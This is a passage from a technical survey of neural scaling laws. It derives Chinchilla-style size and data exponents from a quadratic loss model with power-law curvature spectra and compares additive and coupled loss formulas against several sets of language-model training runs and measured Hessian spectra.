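Li and colleagues find the same crossover in a model trained on random samples. Apart from sampling noise, their optimisation error follows a power law up to a time proportional to d^a, in the notation used here. By then it is about as large as the approximation error, and further training no longer improves the model. They prove upper and lower bounds that agree up to constant factors, which confirms both exponents but does not determine C_1 or C_2.

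### The three-term law

For k far below d^a, the pieces combine into the three-term law given earlier,

L ≈ L* + C_1/d^(a+b-1) + C_2/k^ω.

In Volkova and colleagues' match to the Chinchilla formula, the terms and exponents correspond as follows.

| Chinchilla formula | Quadratic | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| E | L* | none |
| A/N^α | C_1/d^(a+b-1) | α = a + b - 1 |
| B/D^β | C_2/k^ω | β = ω = (a + b - 1)/a |

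The step size γ appears in C_2 but not in C_1 because it affects how quickly the model learns, not what it can represent. The two constants are related by C_2/C_1 = Γ(1+ω)/(2γh_1)^ω, but the quadratic still has as many adjustable quantities as the Chinchilla formula. The five constants E, A, B, α and β correspond to L*, a, b, h_1Δ² and γh_1.

If the match is right, dividing the fitted size exponent by the fitted data exponent gives the curvature exponent, α/β = a, and b = α - a + 1.

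| Fit | α | β | Implied a | Implied b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla constants as printed | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.21 | 0.13 |
| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| AdamW runs of Volkova and colleagues | 0.49 | 0.38 | 1.29 | 0.20 |

In all three rows b lies between 0 and 1, so language models would be in the regime where the textbook 1/k bound is useless. The values of a are close to 1, and Li and colleagues require a > 1 so that the curvatures have a finite sum. In linear regression, this sum is the average squared length of the feature vector, so an a of 0.95 would make that length infinite. The refit does not establish that a is below 1, because its standard errors of 0.02 on each exponent also allow a value slightly above 1.

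Li and colleagues point out that the product aω depends only on the target function, as long as the axes stay the same. It describes how the target's energy is spread over the directions, whatever curvatures the model assigns to them. By the same match, a model whose curvatures decay more slowly would have the same size exponent but a larger data exponent. They call such a model higher-capacity, and the task is easier for it.

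### What holds without exact power laws

The constants C_1, C_2 and C_3 depend on the assumption that curvatures and initial errors follow exact power laws. Volkova and colleagues also prove a more general theorem, which assumes only that the spectrum has a spectral dimension ω. The theorem gives an exact result for the approximation error and an upper bound for the optimisation error.

- The approximation error is asymptotically (c/ω)λ_d^ω.
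- The optimisation error is at most of order k^(-ω), apart from a power of log k, as long as kλ_d ≤ 1. Once kλ_d exceeds 1, it is at most of order e^(-2kλ_d).

The proof splits the integral over σ as it does for unlimited width, but the integral now starts at λ_d. The exponential bound requires no split, because the error along every trainable direction shrinks at least as fast as the error along direction d.

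An upper bound cannot by itself establish a scaling law, since the true error might be much smaller. The exponential bound is very loose at first. For width 100 in the worked example, it takes over at 20,000 steps, where the bound is 0.11 and the true optimisation error is 0.00015. The logarithm in the power-law bound is easier to remove. Truncation only removes terms from the sum, so the optimisation error can never exceed the excess loss at unlimited width, which Bach's sharp result bounds at order k^(-ω) under his slightly stronger definition of spectral dimension.

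The general theorem also shows that a power law in model size needs a stronger assumption than a power law in training steps. The theorem gives the approximation error as a power of λ_d, which is a power of d only if the curvatures follow a power law. Suppose that h_i = e^(-√i), with initial errors chosen so that the loss beyond direction i is proportional to h_i^ω. This spectrum has spectral dimension ω, so at unlimited width the loss still falls as k^(-ω). But the approximation error falls as e^(-ω√d), faster than any power of d. With ω = ½, going from width 100 to 400 would reduce it to 0.7% of its value, and going from 400 to 1,600 would reduce it to 0.005%.

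### What the match to language models assumes

The irreducible error L* is an input, because the spectrum does not determine it. In the regression problem of Li and colleagues, it is half the variance of the random label noise, which gives it a clear meaning but does not predict its value. The derivation explains the two terms that shrink, but it does not explain why E should be 1.7 or 1.8.

Spectral truncation also assumes that a small model trains the d axes of largest curvature. With power-law spectra, these axes also contribute the most to the initial loss, so no other choice of d axes would leave a smaller approximation error. A real network has no access to these axes before training, so many theorists prefer to give the model random mixtures of them. Truncation is also optimal only among choices of axes. A model that could train along the line from the start to the minimum would have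 no approximation error, but truncation excludes this possibility because it fixes the d directions independently of the target.

The weakest assumption is probably identifying d with the number of parameters, N. If d grew as N^p instead, the size exponent would be p(a+b-1), and the implied values of a and b would change. This is plausible because the parameter count of a fixed-depth transformer grows roughly as the square of its layer width.

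Even if d is proportional to N, the two can't be equal if training behaves like plain gradient descent. Chinchilla's training run used batches of 1.5 to 3 million tokens, so it took fewer than a million steps. Plain gradient descent diverges if γh_1 exceeds 2, which keeps 2γh_1k below about 4 million. For a between 0.95 and 1.21, the frontier would have reached at most about 9 million directions. If the model had one trainable direction for each of its 70 billion parameters, its size term would be negligible next to its steps term. But the fitted terms are similar in size, which would require d to be at most about ten million, thousands of times smaller than N. Either most parameters do not count as separate directions, or the optimiser moves through the spectrum much faster than plain gradient descent can.

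Converting steps to tokens is easier. Volkova and colleagues used 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens in every step, so D is 524,288 times k. The conversion changes the coefficient B but leaves the exponent β equal to ω.

Volkova and colleagues do not insist on that equality, however. They note that the quadratic's loss and a language model's loss may be on different scales, and when they compare optimisers they allow a transformation that raises the steps term to the power β/ω. Because this transformation can turn any ω into any β, the spectrum no longer predicts the data exponent, only that the term is a power law. Testing α = a + b - 1 and β = ω as predictions requires leaving the transformation out.

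## Is the loss really a size term plus a steps term, and what split of compute follows?

In the worked example with a = 2 and b = 0, a model of width 100 has a size term of 0.0050, and after 10,000 steps its steps term is 0.0044. Under the three-term law, these add up to an excess loss of 0.0094. The exact value is 0.0057, so the law overestimates the excess loss by about two thirds because it counts some of the loss twice.

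Volkova and colleagues do not work out how much this double counting matters. The calculations below use their formulas but are not in their paper.

### What an extra direction is worth

Suppose we enlarge a model from width d to width d + 1. The new direction starts with a loss of w = ½hx², where h is its curvature and x its initial distance from the bottom. The smaller model keeps this loss forever. The larger model reduces it to w(1 - γh)^(2k) after k steps, so the extra direction has gained

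w[1 - (1 - γh)^(2k)].

Early in training this gain is close to 2γhk times w, which is almost zero for a slow direction. It approaches w only after enough training steps to learn the direction. Under the three-term law, the larger model instead gains all of w from the first step.

Applying the same reasoning to every direction beyond d gives an exact expression for the excess loss at width d:

excess loss at unlimited width + ½ Σ_(i>d) h_i x_i² [1 - (1 - γh_i)^(2k)].

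The first part is approximately C_2/k^ω. The sum is the true cost of limited width. While k is far below d^a, each bracket is close to 2γh_i k, and with power-law spectra the sum becomes

γh_1²Δ² k / ((2a+b-1) d^(2a+b-1)).

This is on the order of k/d^a times the size term C_1/d^(a+b-1). In the worked example, at width 100 and 100 steps, it is 0.000017 and the size term is 0.005.

The incomplete gamma function shows the same cancellation. For small τ = 2γh_1k/d^a,

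Γ(ω, τ) = Γ(ω) - τ^ω/ω + τ^(ω+1)/(ω+1) - …,

and substituting this into the formula for the optimisation error gives

optimisation error ≈ C_2/k^ω - C_1/d^(a+b-1) + (a term of order k/d^(2a+b-1)).

The truncated optimisation error therefore lacks a piece equal to the approximation error. When we add the approximation error, the two cancel at leading order, and only the much smaller correction remains. In Volkova and colleagues' proof, the bound on the optimisation error contains the term -λ_d^ω, which they then absorb into the bound of order k^(-ω). Dropping a negative term keeps the upper bound valid, but it removes the piece that would have cancelled the size term.

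The three-term law is still correct in a weak sense, because the ratio of the law to the true excess loss tends to 1 when k is far below d^a. But the ratio also tends to 1 for the steps term C_2/k^ω alone, so this limit is not evidence for the size term.

### One curve for every width

For large d, the exact excess loss has a simple structure at any stage of training:

excess loss ≈ C_1 d^(-aω) F(τ), with F(τ) = 1 + ωτ^(-ω) Γ(ω, τ).

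The scaling function F depends on width and steps only through τ, which is proportional to k/d^a. If we multiply each model's excess loss by d^(aω) and plot it against k/d^a, all widths therefore fall on a single curve. The three-term law has the same structure, with 1 + Γ(1+ω)τ^(-ω) in place of F.

When a = 2 and b = 1, we have ω = 1 and Γ(1, τ) = e^(-τ). In units of the approximation error, the excess loss is then exactly 1 + e^(-τ)/τ, while the simple sum gives 1 + 1/τ.

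| τ | Exact, 1 + e^(-τ)/τ | Simple sum, 1 + 1/τ | Sum too high by | Larger term alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100.005 | 101 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10.05 | 11 | 9.5% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.213 | 3 | 36% | 2 |
| 1 | 1.368 | 2 | 46% | 1 |
| 2 | 1.068 | 1.5 | 40% | 1 |
| 5 | 1.001 | 1.2 | 20% | 1 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 1.1 | 10% | 1 |

The error peaks at 47% near τ = 1.15, and it stays at about 10% or more while the number of steps grows a hundredfold. In this case, the larger of the two terms alone is closer to the true value than their sum for every τ.

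The error is larger for smaller ω. At τ = 1, the sum is 66% too high for ω = ½ and 72% too high for ω = 0.37, which is roughly the data exponent that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to the Chinchilla runs.

The sum is least accurate where the two terms have similar values, which is a problem for the derivation because people train language models in that range. With the refitted constants, Chinchilla's size and data terms are nearly equal. The quadratic predicts the formula's exponents, but with spectral truncation it does not predict that the terms add in this range.

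Real networks of different sizes do seem to follow a single curve. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained transformers with roughly 10 to 80 million parameters on small generated images and on records of chess games. Each model trained for its estimated compute-optimal number of tokens. They subtracted the irreducible error from every loss curve and rescaled the result so that both training time and loss equalled 1 at the end of the run. The curves for different sizes then coincided. When the step size decayed to zero during training, the curves differed, for much of the decay, by less than a single model's loss varied between random seeds.

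Qiu and colleagues prove that a sum of two power laws produces this collapse when the training length is a fixed multiple of the compute-optimal one. But the collapse doesn't require that sum. If every model stops at the same τ = τ*, its rescaled loss at a fraction x of training is F(xτ*)/F(τ*), which doesn't depend on width, whatever the function F is. Their results support this reading, since the collapse persisted under step-size schedules that bent the curves too much for a sum of power laws to fit.

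It did depend on using the right relation between model size and training length. For chess, Qiu and colleagues estimated that the compute-optimal number of tokens grows as the 1.02 power of the parameter count. When they used a power of 1.2 instead, the curves separated. In the quadratic, this power would be a, if width is proportional to parameters and steps to tokens.

### The compute-optimal split

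A fixed amount of compute can train a large model briefly or a small one for longer. Suppose that each step takes compute proportional to d, so that a run of k steps takes C = dk in suitable units. This matches the usual estimate that training a transformer takes about 6ND arithmetic operations.

Substituting k = C/d into the definition of τ gives d = (2γh_1C/τ)^(1/(1+a)), and the excess loss becomes

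C_1 (2γh_1C)^(-aω/(1+a)) × τ^(aω/(1+a)) F(τ).

The budget appears only in the first factor and the choice of split only in the second. The best τ is therefore the same for every budget, and it follows that

- the best width d grows as C^(1/(1+a)),
- the best number of steps k grows as C^(a/(1+a)), and
- the excess loss falls as C^(-aω/(1+a)).

This argument requires only a scaling function for which the second factor has a minimum, so the terms don't have to add. Such a minimum exists here because F grows like τ^(-ω) for small τ and levels off at 1 for large τ.

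The exact function does change the best τ. For a = 2 and b = 1, using the simple sum means minimising τ^(2/3) + τ^(-1/3), which gives τ = 0.5. With the exact F, the condition is 2τ = (1 + 3τ)e^(-τ), which gives τ of about 0.77. Compared with the simple sum's optimum at the same budget, the true optimum is a model about 13% narrower, trained for about 15% more steps.

Using the split of compute that minimizes the sum raises the excess loss by only 3.6%, but the sum is much less accurate about where the loss comes from. At the sum's optimum, the steps term is always a times the size term, so for a = 2 the size term would be a third of the excess loss. At the true optimum, the approximation error makes up 62% of the excess loss. Someone who trusted the sum would conclude that most of the remaining loss was due to short training, when most of it could not be removed without a wider model.

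Matching the quadratic to the Chinchilla formula gives α = aβ, and these results become the familiar rules N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)). The constants Hoffmann and colleagues reported give exponents of 0.45 for N and 0.55 for D, while the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives 0.51 and 0.49. The optimal number of tokens per parameter scales as C^((a-1)/(a+1)), so it is constant only if a = 1. Schaeffer and colleagues found that it stays at about 20 under all three readings of Chinchilla's parameter counts. In the quadratic model, this implies that the curvatures decay as a power law with exponent a close to 1.

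### Do size and data add in real language models?

If the two terms add, the difference in loss between a small and a large model does not depend on how much text they have trained on. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points this out and reports a set of runs in which the gaps between model sizes do vary with the amount of unique text. The gap would also vary under spectral truncation, growing from zero at the start of training to the full difference in approximation error.

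Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta (2026) ran the most direct test in *Skaling*, using Farseer, a public collection of 404 training runs with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and 1 to 512 billion tokens. Before choosing any formula, they fitted a small polynomial surface around each run and calculated its derivatives. For any additive law, power law or not, the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D is zero. Their estimates were non-zero throughout the grid and mostly negative, so extra parameters generally help more when there is more data.

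Spectral truncation predicts the same sign, because the value of an extra direction always increases with k, but it predicts a different strength. Doubling the number of steps doubles that value while τ is small and adds nothing to it once τ is large. On the Farseer runs, the value of an extra parameter grew roughly as D^0.13, so doubling the data raised it by only about 9%. This exponent is an average over the whole grid and could be larger in some regions, but it suggests that real models are much closer to additive than the truncated quadratic is.

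Videau and colleagues then proposed a formula with one more constant,

L = E + (A/N^p + B/D^q)^m,

which is the Chinchilla formula when m = 1. If m is below 1, the mixed derivative is negative. They fitted m = 0.41 to the Farseer runs and m = 0.31 to a grid of 134 runs of their own. On runs held out from within the range of the data, the average error fell from 0.77% to 0.41% on Farseer and from 0.81% to 0.33% on their own grid. For much larger runs, outside the range of both sizes and token counts, the improvement was inconsistent. The error dropped from 5.17% to 0.70% on their own grid but only from 2.46% to 2.31% on Farseer.

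Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, found nearly the same coupling in separate runs, using models with 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens. The errors of their Chinchilla fit rose with D for small models and fell with D for large ones. The coupled formula, with m = 0.41, removed most of this pattern. When they predicted the 1.7-billion-parameter model's losses from those of smaller models, the coupled formula had a typical error of 0.0056, compared with 0.0174 for the additive formula.

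Both teams considered and rejected a seemingly simpler formula that keeps the sum and adds a product term proportional to 1/(N^r D^s). The product term needs a negative coefficient to make the mixed derivative negative, and the formula can then predict a higher loss for a larger model. The quadratic's width correction, k/d^(2a+b-1), makes the mixed derivative negative with a positive coefficient because it grows with k. But it is valid only while k is far below d^a, so it can't serve as a general formula. Models built on random features produce another kind of cross term.

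The coupling in these experiments is harder to interpret because the number of tokens is not a fixed multiple of the number of steps. Ajroldi and colleagues used the best batch size for each run, which they found to grow as N^0.145 D^0.46. The number of steps therefore grows only as D^0.54 and, for a given D, is lower for larger models. A loss that was exactly additive in model size and steps would then show a negative mixed derivative in N and D. Videau and colleagues also increased the batch size with model size on their own grid, and they acknowledge that the training recipe can change the apparent coupling.

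The other is the choice of runs. According to *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), runs that all have the same number of tokens per parameter cannot separate an interaction from the size and data terms. If a is close to 1, such runs all have the same τ, so they measure the scaling function F at a single point, which cannot determine its shape. A developer who always trains at 20 tokens per parameter could therefore use the additive formula without noticing that it was wrong.

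The strength of the coupling also varies with the kind of text. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted 117 runs of models trained on code. A formula with nine constants, in which the data exponent depends on model size, had an average error of 0.82%, against 1.03% for the Chinchilla formula. Videau and colleagues refitted 117 code runs, probably the same ones, and found the opposite ranking on held-out runs, where the error was 0.89% for the nine-constant formula and 0.28% for Chinchilla's. Their coupled formula did slightly better, at 0.24%, with m = 0.77. The loss therefore seems closer to additive on code than on ordinary text, and the nine-constant formula is evidently difficult to fit.

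### The original Chinchilla runs

The 245 runs that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered are a natural test of the formula, since it was proposed for them. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, excluded the same five outliers and compared the formula with two general-purpose methods, a small neural network and kernel regression. Neither assumes a particular relation between N, D and the loss. They trained each method on 80% of the runs and tested it on the other 20%, repeating this for 20 random splits. Both alternatives had just over half the formula's mean squared error on the test runs.

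They also fitted a separate curve E_N + B_N/D^(β_N) for each model size. These curves had a mean squared error of 0.000078, compared with 0.00048 for the single formula. The separate curves fit better partly because they have many more constants, but their data exponents also varied considerably, from about 0.3 to 0.6. Truncation would produce some variation of this sort. For a = 2 and b = 1, the optimisation error falls at a given moment as if its exponent were 1 + τ, so over the same range of steps a narrow model appears to have a larger data exponent than a wide one.

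Barkeshli and colleagues conclude that the formula has no strong theoretical basis and recommend replacing it with regression. But their regression gives nearly the same compute-optimal exponents.

| Method | Exponent of N | Exponent of D | Exponent of the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla formula, refitted | 0.513 | 0.487 | 0.178 |
| Neural network regression | 0.482 | 0.504 | 0.16 |

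The scaling argument leads us to expect that a formula with the wrong shape can still give roughly the right exponents for dividing up a compute budget.

The coupled formula explains little of the misfit on these runs. Videau and colleagues fitted m = 0.77 to them, and the error on held-out runs within the range of the data fell only from 0.63% to 0.61%. For the largest model, the error rose from 1.16% to 1.28%. Both changes are smaller than the variation between their repeated fits, the second by a wide margin. So the regressions probably reflect some other departure from the formula, perhaps in the shape of the individual curves.

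Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, changed the formula in another way. They replaced the excess loss with

(L_0 - E) × h/(1 + h),

where L_0 is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, about 10.4 for Chinchilla. The quantity h is the sum of a size term, a term for the total number of tokens seen, and an overfitting term that grows with model size and shrinks with the number of distinct tokens. When h is small and data is plentiful, the expression reduces to the Chinchilla formula. When h is large, the loss levels off at L_0 instead of growing without limit, which repairs the formula's absurd predictions for very short training runs.

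Bryant and Liu fitted this formula to the roughly 90% of Chinchilla runs that used the least compute, then used it to predict the runs that used the most. The typical relative error was about 0.8%, against 2.3% for the Chinchilla formula. They tested the formula twice on each of nine datasets, once on held-out high-compute runs and once on held-out runs with the most data. It had the lowest error in 16 of the 18 comparisons.

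The formula has eight fitted constants instead of five, but it was tested on runs left out of the fit, so the extra flexibility alone would not guarantee better predictions. Both of its additions make size and data interact. The function h/(1 + h) flattens as h grows, which gives a negative mixed derivative, as an m below 1 does. The overfitting term also gives a negative mixed derivative in a single pass through the data. For Chinchilla, h is only about 0.03, so the flattening lowers the predicted excess loss by only about 3%, far less than the truncated quadratic would. The quadratic also has no counterpart to the overfitting term, because its gradients are exact averages over all possible data.

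In their robustness study, Schaeffer and colleagues altered the parameter counts in several ways, such as multiplying them by a constant, adding a constant or raising them to a power, and refitted the same additive formula each time. Multiplying every count by a constant left α almost unchanged, while adding a constant gave values of α from 0.20 to 0.48. Raising the counts to a power s divided α by s, so the fitted size exponent depends directly on how model size is defined. The study shows that Chinchilla's advice survives moderate errors in N. It is sometimes read as a defence of the formula itself, but it can't show whether the terms add, because every fit assumed that they do.

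### How the choice of formula changes the implied spectrum

Videau and colleagues point out that the coupled formula has the same compute-optimal rule as the additive one, because raising the sum to a power m changes the loss but not the location of the minimum. The optimal split can still differ because fitting the two formulas gives different constants. On the Farseer runs, the additive fit implies that the best number of tokens per parameter rises slowly with compute C, as C^0.03, whereas the coupled fit implies that it falls as C^(-0.11). Estimates made directly from the slopes of the loss surface give about C^(-0.15). Extrapolating to 2 × 10^25 operations gives about 380 tokens per parameter with the additive formula and 20 to 40 with the other methods. On Meta's own grid, the coupled fit implies a rising ratio, so the direction of the trend is not a general property of language models.

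The choice of formula also affects the spectrum inferred from fitted exponents. In the coupled formula, the gap between a fully trained model's loss and E shrinks as N^(-pm), so pm takes the place of α, and qm takes the place of β. The table converts both kinds of fit into a and b as before, with a = α/β and b = α - a + 1.

| Runs | Formula | m | E | Size exponent | Data exponent | Implied a | Implied b |
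|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | additive | 1 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 1.13 | 0.15 |
| Farseer | coupled | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| Meta's own grid | additive | 1 | 1.75 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 1.10 | 0.24 |
| Meta's own grid | coupled | 0.31 | 1.14 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 1.16 | 0.07 |
| OpenEuroLLM | additive | 1 | 1.42 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 0.17 |
| OpenEuroLLM | coupled | 0.41 | 1.03 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.40 | -0.20 |

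The three additive fits agree closely, with *a* near 1.1 in each. The coupled fits predict held-out losses better, but their values of *a* range from 0.82 to 1.40. They also give a lower *E*, which is almost zero for Farseer. Videau and colleagues do not take this to mean that text has no irreducible error. None of the runs is long enough for the loss to level off, so a lower *E* with a slower decay can fit the same data as a higher *E* with a faster decay. On the OpenEuroLLM runs, the implied *b* is negative, which in the quadratic would mean that the initial errors grow along the list of directions instead of shrinking.

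## Where do the spectral exponents come from, and do real data and networks show them?

In a linear regression, a and b have concrete meanings. The model predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features, and training adjusts the weights to minimise the squared error. Correlated features can always be rotated into uncorrelated ones, and the curvature h_i is then the average square of the i-th feature over all examples. The curvature exponent a therefore measures how quickly this average falls from the features that vary most between examples to those that vary least.

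Since the weights start at zero, x_i is the weight that the best solution gives to feature i, and h_i x_i² is the part of the target's variation that this feature accounts for. The target exponent b measures how much the target depends on weak features. The strong features nearly suffice when b is large, whereas the best solution gives weak and strong features weights of similar size when b is zero. On the MNIST digits, a was 1.37 and b was close to zero. A plausible reason is that the images differ most in where the bulk of the ink lies, while telling a 3 from an 8 depends on a few small strokes.

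### Smooth functions of many inputs

Bach gives a standard example in which smoothness determines both exponents. The target function has m input variables and about t derivatives, and the model's features suit functions with about s derivatives, where s > m/2. He states that a = 2s/m and b = 2t/m.

The value of a comes from counting waves. Any such function is a sum of waves, and in m dimensions the number of waves with frequency below r grows as r^m, so the i-th lowest frequency is about i^(1/m). Features suited to functions with s derivatives have a variance that falls as the frequency to the power -2s, or about i^(-2s/m).

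The value b = 2t/m seems to need a correction. A typical function with t derivatives has squared wave coefficients proportional to i^(-(1+2t/m)). These coefficients are the contributions h_i x_i², so a + b = 1 + 2t/m, which gives b = 1 + 2(t - s)/m. The size exponent a + b - 1 is then 2t/m, the classical rate for approximating smooth functions. This exponent depends only on the target, as Li and colleagues' argument requires. With b = 2t/m, it would also depend on s. The corrected data exponent is ω = t/s.

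High-dimensional inputs make both exponents small. For a target with two derivatives, the size exponent is 2 with two input variables, 0.2 with twenty and 0.004 with a thousand. Halving the approximation error takes 32 times as many directions with twenty variables and 2^250 times as many with a thousand. The data exponent, t/s, is smaller than the size exponent, 2t/m, because s must exceed m/2.

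A size exponent of 0.34 would require t = 0.17m, so either the target is extremely smooth or the effective dimension is low. If the target had two derivatives, m would be about 12. Some theorists therefore take m to be the dimension of a surface that the data lie near, which can be far smaller than the number of input variables. Barkeshli and colleagues object that token sequences are discrete and have no obvious surface of this kind.

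### How precisely do fitted exponents determine a and b?

Dividing the size exponent by the data exponent gave a ≈ 1.2 for the printed Chinchilla constants, 0.95 for the refit and 1.3 for the AdamW runs. The differences between these values are less certain than they look, because a ratio of two uncertain numbers is more uncertain than either. If the errors in α and β are independent, the refit gives a = 0.95 ± 0.08 and b = 0.40 ± 0.06, and the AdamW runs give a = 1.29 ± 0.16 and b = 0.20 ± 0.14.

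The margins for AdamW are probably too narrow. Volkova and colleagues left out one run at a time, refitted the formula and reported the standard deviation of the results. The usual jackknife standard error is √(n-1) times that standard deviation for n runs, which would be four times for 17 runs. They also found that each exponent trades off against its prefactor, as β does in the Chinchilla refit. Their separate fits for four other optimisers imply values of a between 1.42 and 1.70.

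The training recipe may matter even more. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on the same web text using two recipes. With standard settings, the size and data exponents averaged 0.35 and 0.51, so a would be 0.69. With maximal update parameterisation, a rule for adjusting initial weights and step sizes as networks get wider, they averaged 0.50 and 0.41, so a would be 1.23. The runs also differed in batch size and context length (the number of tokens in each training sequence), but they used the same text. So if the match to the quadratic is right, a cannot be a property of the text alone.

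### Word frequencies, a spectrum that can be counted

For one simple language model, we can measure the curvatures directly from a text. In *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, Kunstner and Bach study a table with one row and one column for each of the V words in the vocabulary. The entry in row i and column j estimates how often word j follows word i, and training minimises the squared error. Its curvature is the frequency of word i, and its initial error is the frequency with which word j follows word i.

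According to Zipf's law, the r-th most common word in a text has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/r, so a is 1. Kunstner and Bach also assume that the words following any given word, once sorted by frequency, obey the same law. Every row then starts with the same total squared error, so b is zero. This gives a + b = 1, the boundary case where ω is zero and the initial loss of an infinite model diverges.

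With a finite vocabulary, the loss falls with the logarithm of the number of steps. Under Zipf's law, the words ranked 10 to 100 account for about as much text as those ranked 100 to 1,000, and about as much of the initial loss. Each group takes ten times as long to learn as the one before it. Every tenfold increase in training therefore removes the same amount of loss, whereas under a power law it would remove the same fraction of the remaining loss.

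Kunstner and Bach prove that, for a large vocabulary size V, gradient descent reduces the excess loss to a fraction ε of its initial value after about ½V^(1-ε) steps. For V = 32,000, halving the excess loss takes about 90 steps, and reducing it to a tenth takes about 5,700. With a vocabulary ten times larger, these reductions would take about 3 and 8 times as many steps, respectively. As ε shrinks, the number of steps becomes almost proportional to V. No power law in the number of steps k alone can describe this, because after any fixed number of steps the fraction of excess loss removed tends to zero as the vocabulary grows.

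Sign descent, used here as a simple stand-in for the optimiser Adam, changes each entry by a fixed amount γ in the direction that reduces the loss. The model then learns rare words as fast as common ones. But an entry that has reached its target keeps jumping back and forth across it, with an error of about γ/2. Reaching the largest targets in k steps requires γ to be roughly proportional to 1/k. With all V entries in a row jumping this way, the relative error is about V/(4ζ(2)k²), where ζ(2) = π²/6. The number of steps needed to reach a given relative error therefore grows as √V. For V = 32,000, sign descent needs about 200 steps to reduce the excess loss to a tenth, compared with 5,700 for gradient descent.

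Sign descent's advantage over gradient descent depends on the spectrum. If word frequencies fell faster than 1/r, gradient descent would follow an ordinary power law with ω = 1 - 1/a and would not slow down as the vocabulary grew, but sign descent would still need √V steps. Kunstner and Bach tested both predictions on word pairs from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The measured losses differed slightly from the predicted curves, partly because convergence to the large-V limit is slow when a = 1.

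This model produces a data exponent of 0.37 only if a is about 1.6, which is far from Zipf's law. Word frequencies alone therefore don't explain the data term of the Chinchilla formula, at least under plain gradient descent on this table. Large language models also use much more context than a single preceding word, so their curvatures have to be measured in the networks themselves.

### Spectra measured in networks

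In *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022) reported that the Hessian eigenvalues of well-trained networks decay as a power law. In *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025) found the same decay in both convolutional networks and large language models. They could also use this structure to predict, during training, how well a given language model would generalise.

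*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) points out that these fits use only a fixed number of the largest positive eigenvalues. The paper gives a distribution in which one exponent describes how quickly the largest eigenvalues decay and another describes how densely eigenvalues are packed near zero. The spectral dimension ω depends on the eigenvalues near zero, so a power law among the largest eigenvalues does not determine it.

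The deepest measurement comes from Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*. They trained a transformer with 150 million parameters, excluding token embeddings, on 3 billion tokens of web text. Its Hessian is too large to store, but a computer can multiply it by a vector without writing it out. They used a technique called Lanczos quadrature, which estimates how many eigenvalues exceed any given size, with 1,200 such products, each computed over 10 million tokens. The estimates reached eigenvalues about 1.5 million times smaller than the largest, and the technique recovered known spectra accurately in tests.

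That depth is enough for many of the training runs. With 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each batch, a run on 3 billion tokens takes about 46,000 steps. In that many steps, even at the largest stable step size, plain gradient descent would make little progress along directions with less than about 1/180,000 of the largest curvature. The measurement extends to even smaller curvatures.

Meterez and colleagues measured the spectra of the full Hessian, which has some negative eigenvalues, and the Gauss–Newton matrix, which has none because it leaves out the curvature of the network's outputs as functions of its parameters. For batches of 1 or 64 sequences, each spectrum has a distinct head of about 8,000 large eigenvalues, close to the vocabulary size of 8,192, and these belong mainly to the final layer. A power-law tail follows the head, with a ≈ 0.96 for the Gauss–Newton matrix and 0.65 for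 the Hessian. Neither the batch size nor Adam's rescaling of the gradients changed the tail's exponent, and the spectrum hardly changed during the second half of training.

A convex quadratic corresponds to the Gauss–Newton matrix, and 0.96 is close to the 0.95 implied by the refitted Chinchilla constants. But the 0.96 comes from only one network, and the implied values for other experiments range widely.

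It is also unclear whether a whole network has a single curvature exponent. *Spectral Asymptotics of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2026) examined the curvature along directions taken from each layer's gradient, and reports that it is a power of the gradient's strength in that direction, with an exponent that depends on the layer type, architecture and task. If the layers' spectra decay at different rates, the slowest-decaying ones dominate the tail of the combined spectrum. However, Meterez and colleagues found that the directions in the tail were spread across all layer types, roughly in proportion to their parameter counts, so no single type dominated.

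Other measurements show bends in the spectrum. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) studies a related matrix, which measures how distinguishable a model's predictions become after a small change. A power law fitted eigenvalues 2 to 80 very well, but every spectrum bent further down the list, where the typical exponent was 1.73. Over the full list, a single power law was the preferred description for fewer than 7% of model-context pairs.

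For data covariances, the evidence is weaker. *More Than Efficiency* (2026) analysed Sentence-T5 embeddings of texts from several datasets. The eigenvalues of their covariance fell roughly on a straight line on log-log axes. However, the fitting method used whichever starting point gave the best power-law fit for each dataset, and it allowed tails of as few as ten eigenvalues.

### Power laws without power laws in the data

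Many theories trace the power laws in the loss to power laws in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues tested this idea using data without those power laws. They generated a random graph with 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 edges, in which every pair of nodes had the same chance of being connected. They then produced sequences by moving repeatedly from the current node to a neighbour chosen uniformly at random, and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next node.

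These sequences contain no power laws. All nodes appear with similar frequency, the eigenvalues of the graph follow a semicircle distribution, and correlations along a walk decay exponentially. The loss still followed power laws in both model size and data. The power-law fits had about one seventh of the squared error of the best exponential fits for model size and one twenty-fourth for data.

Barkeshli and colleagues then moved towards real language in stages. They used sequences generated from the frequencies of real word pairs, then text generated by small transformers with one or two layers, and finally real text. The table gives the average exponents for two-layer networks with maximal update parameterisation, and the a and b they would imply in the quadratic.

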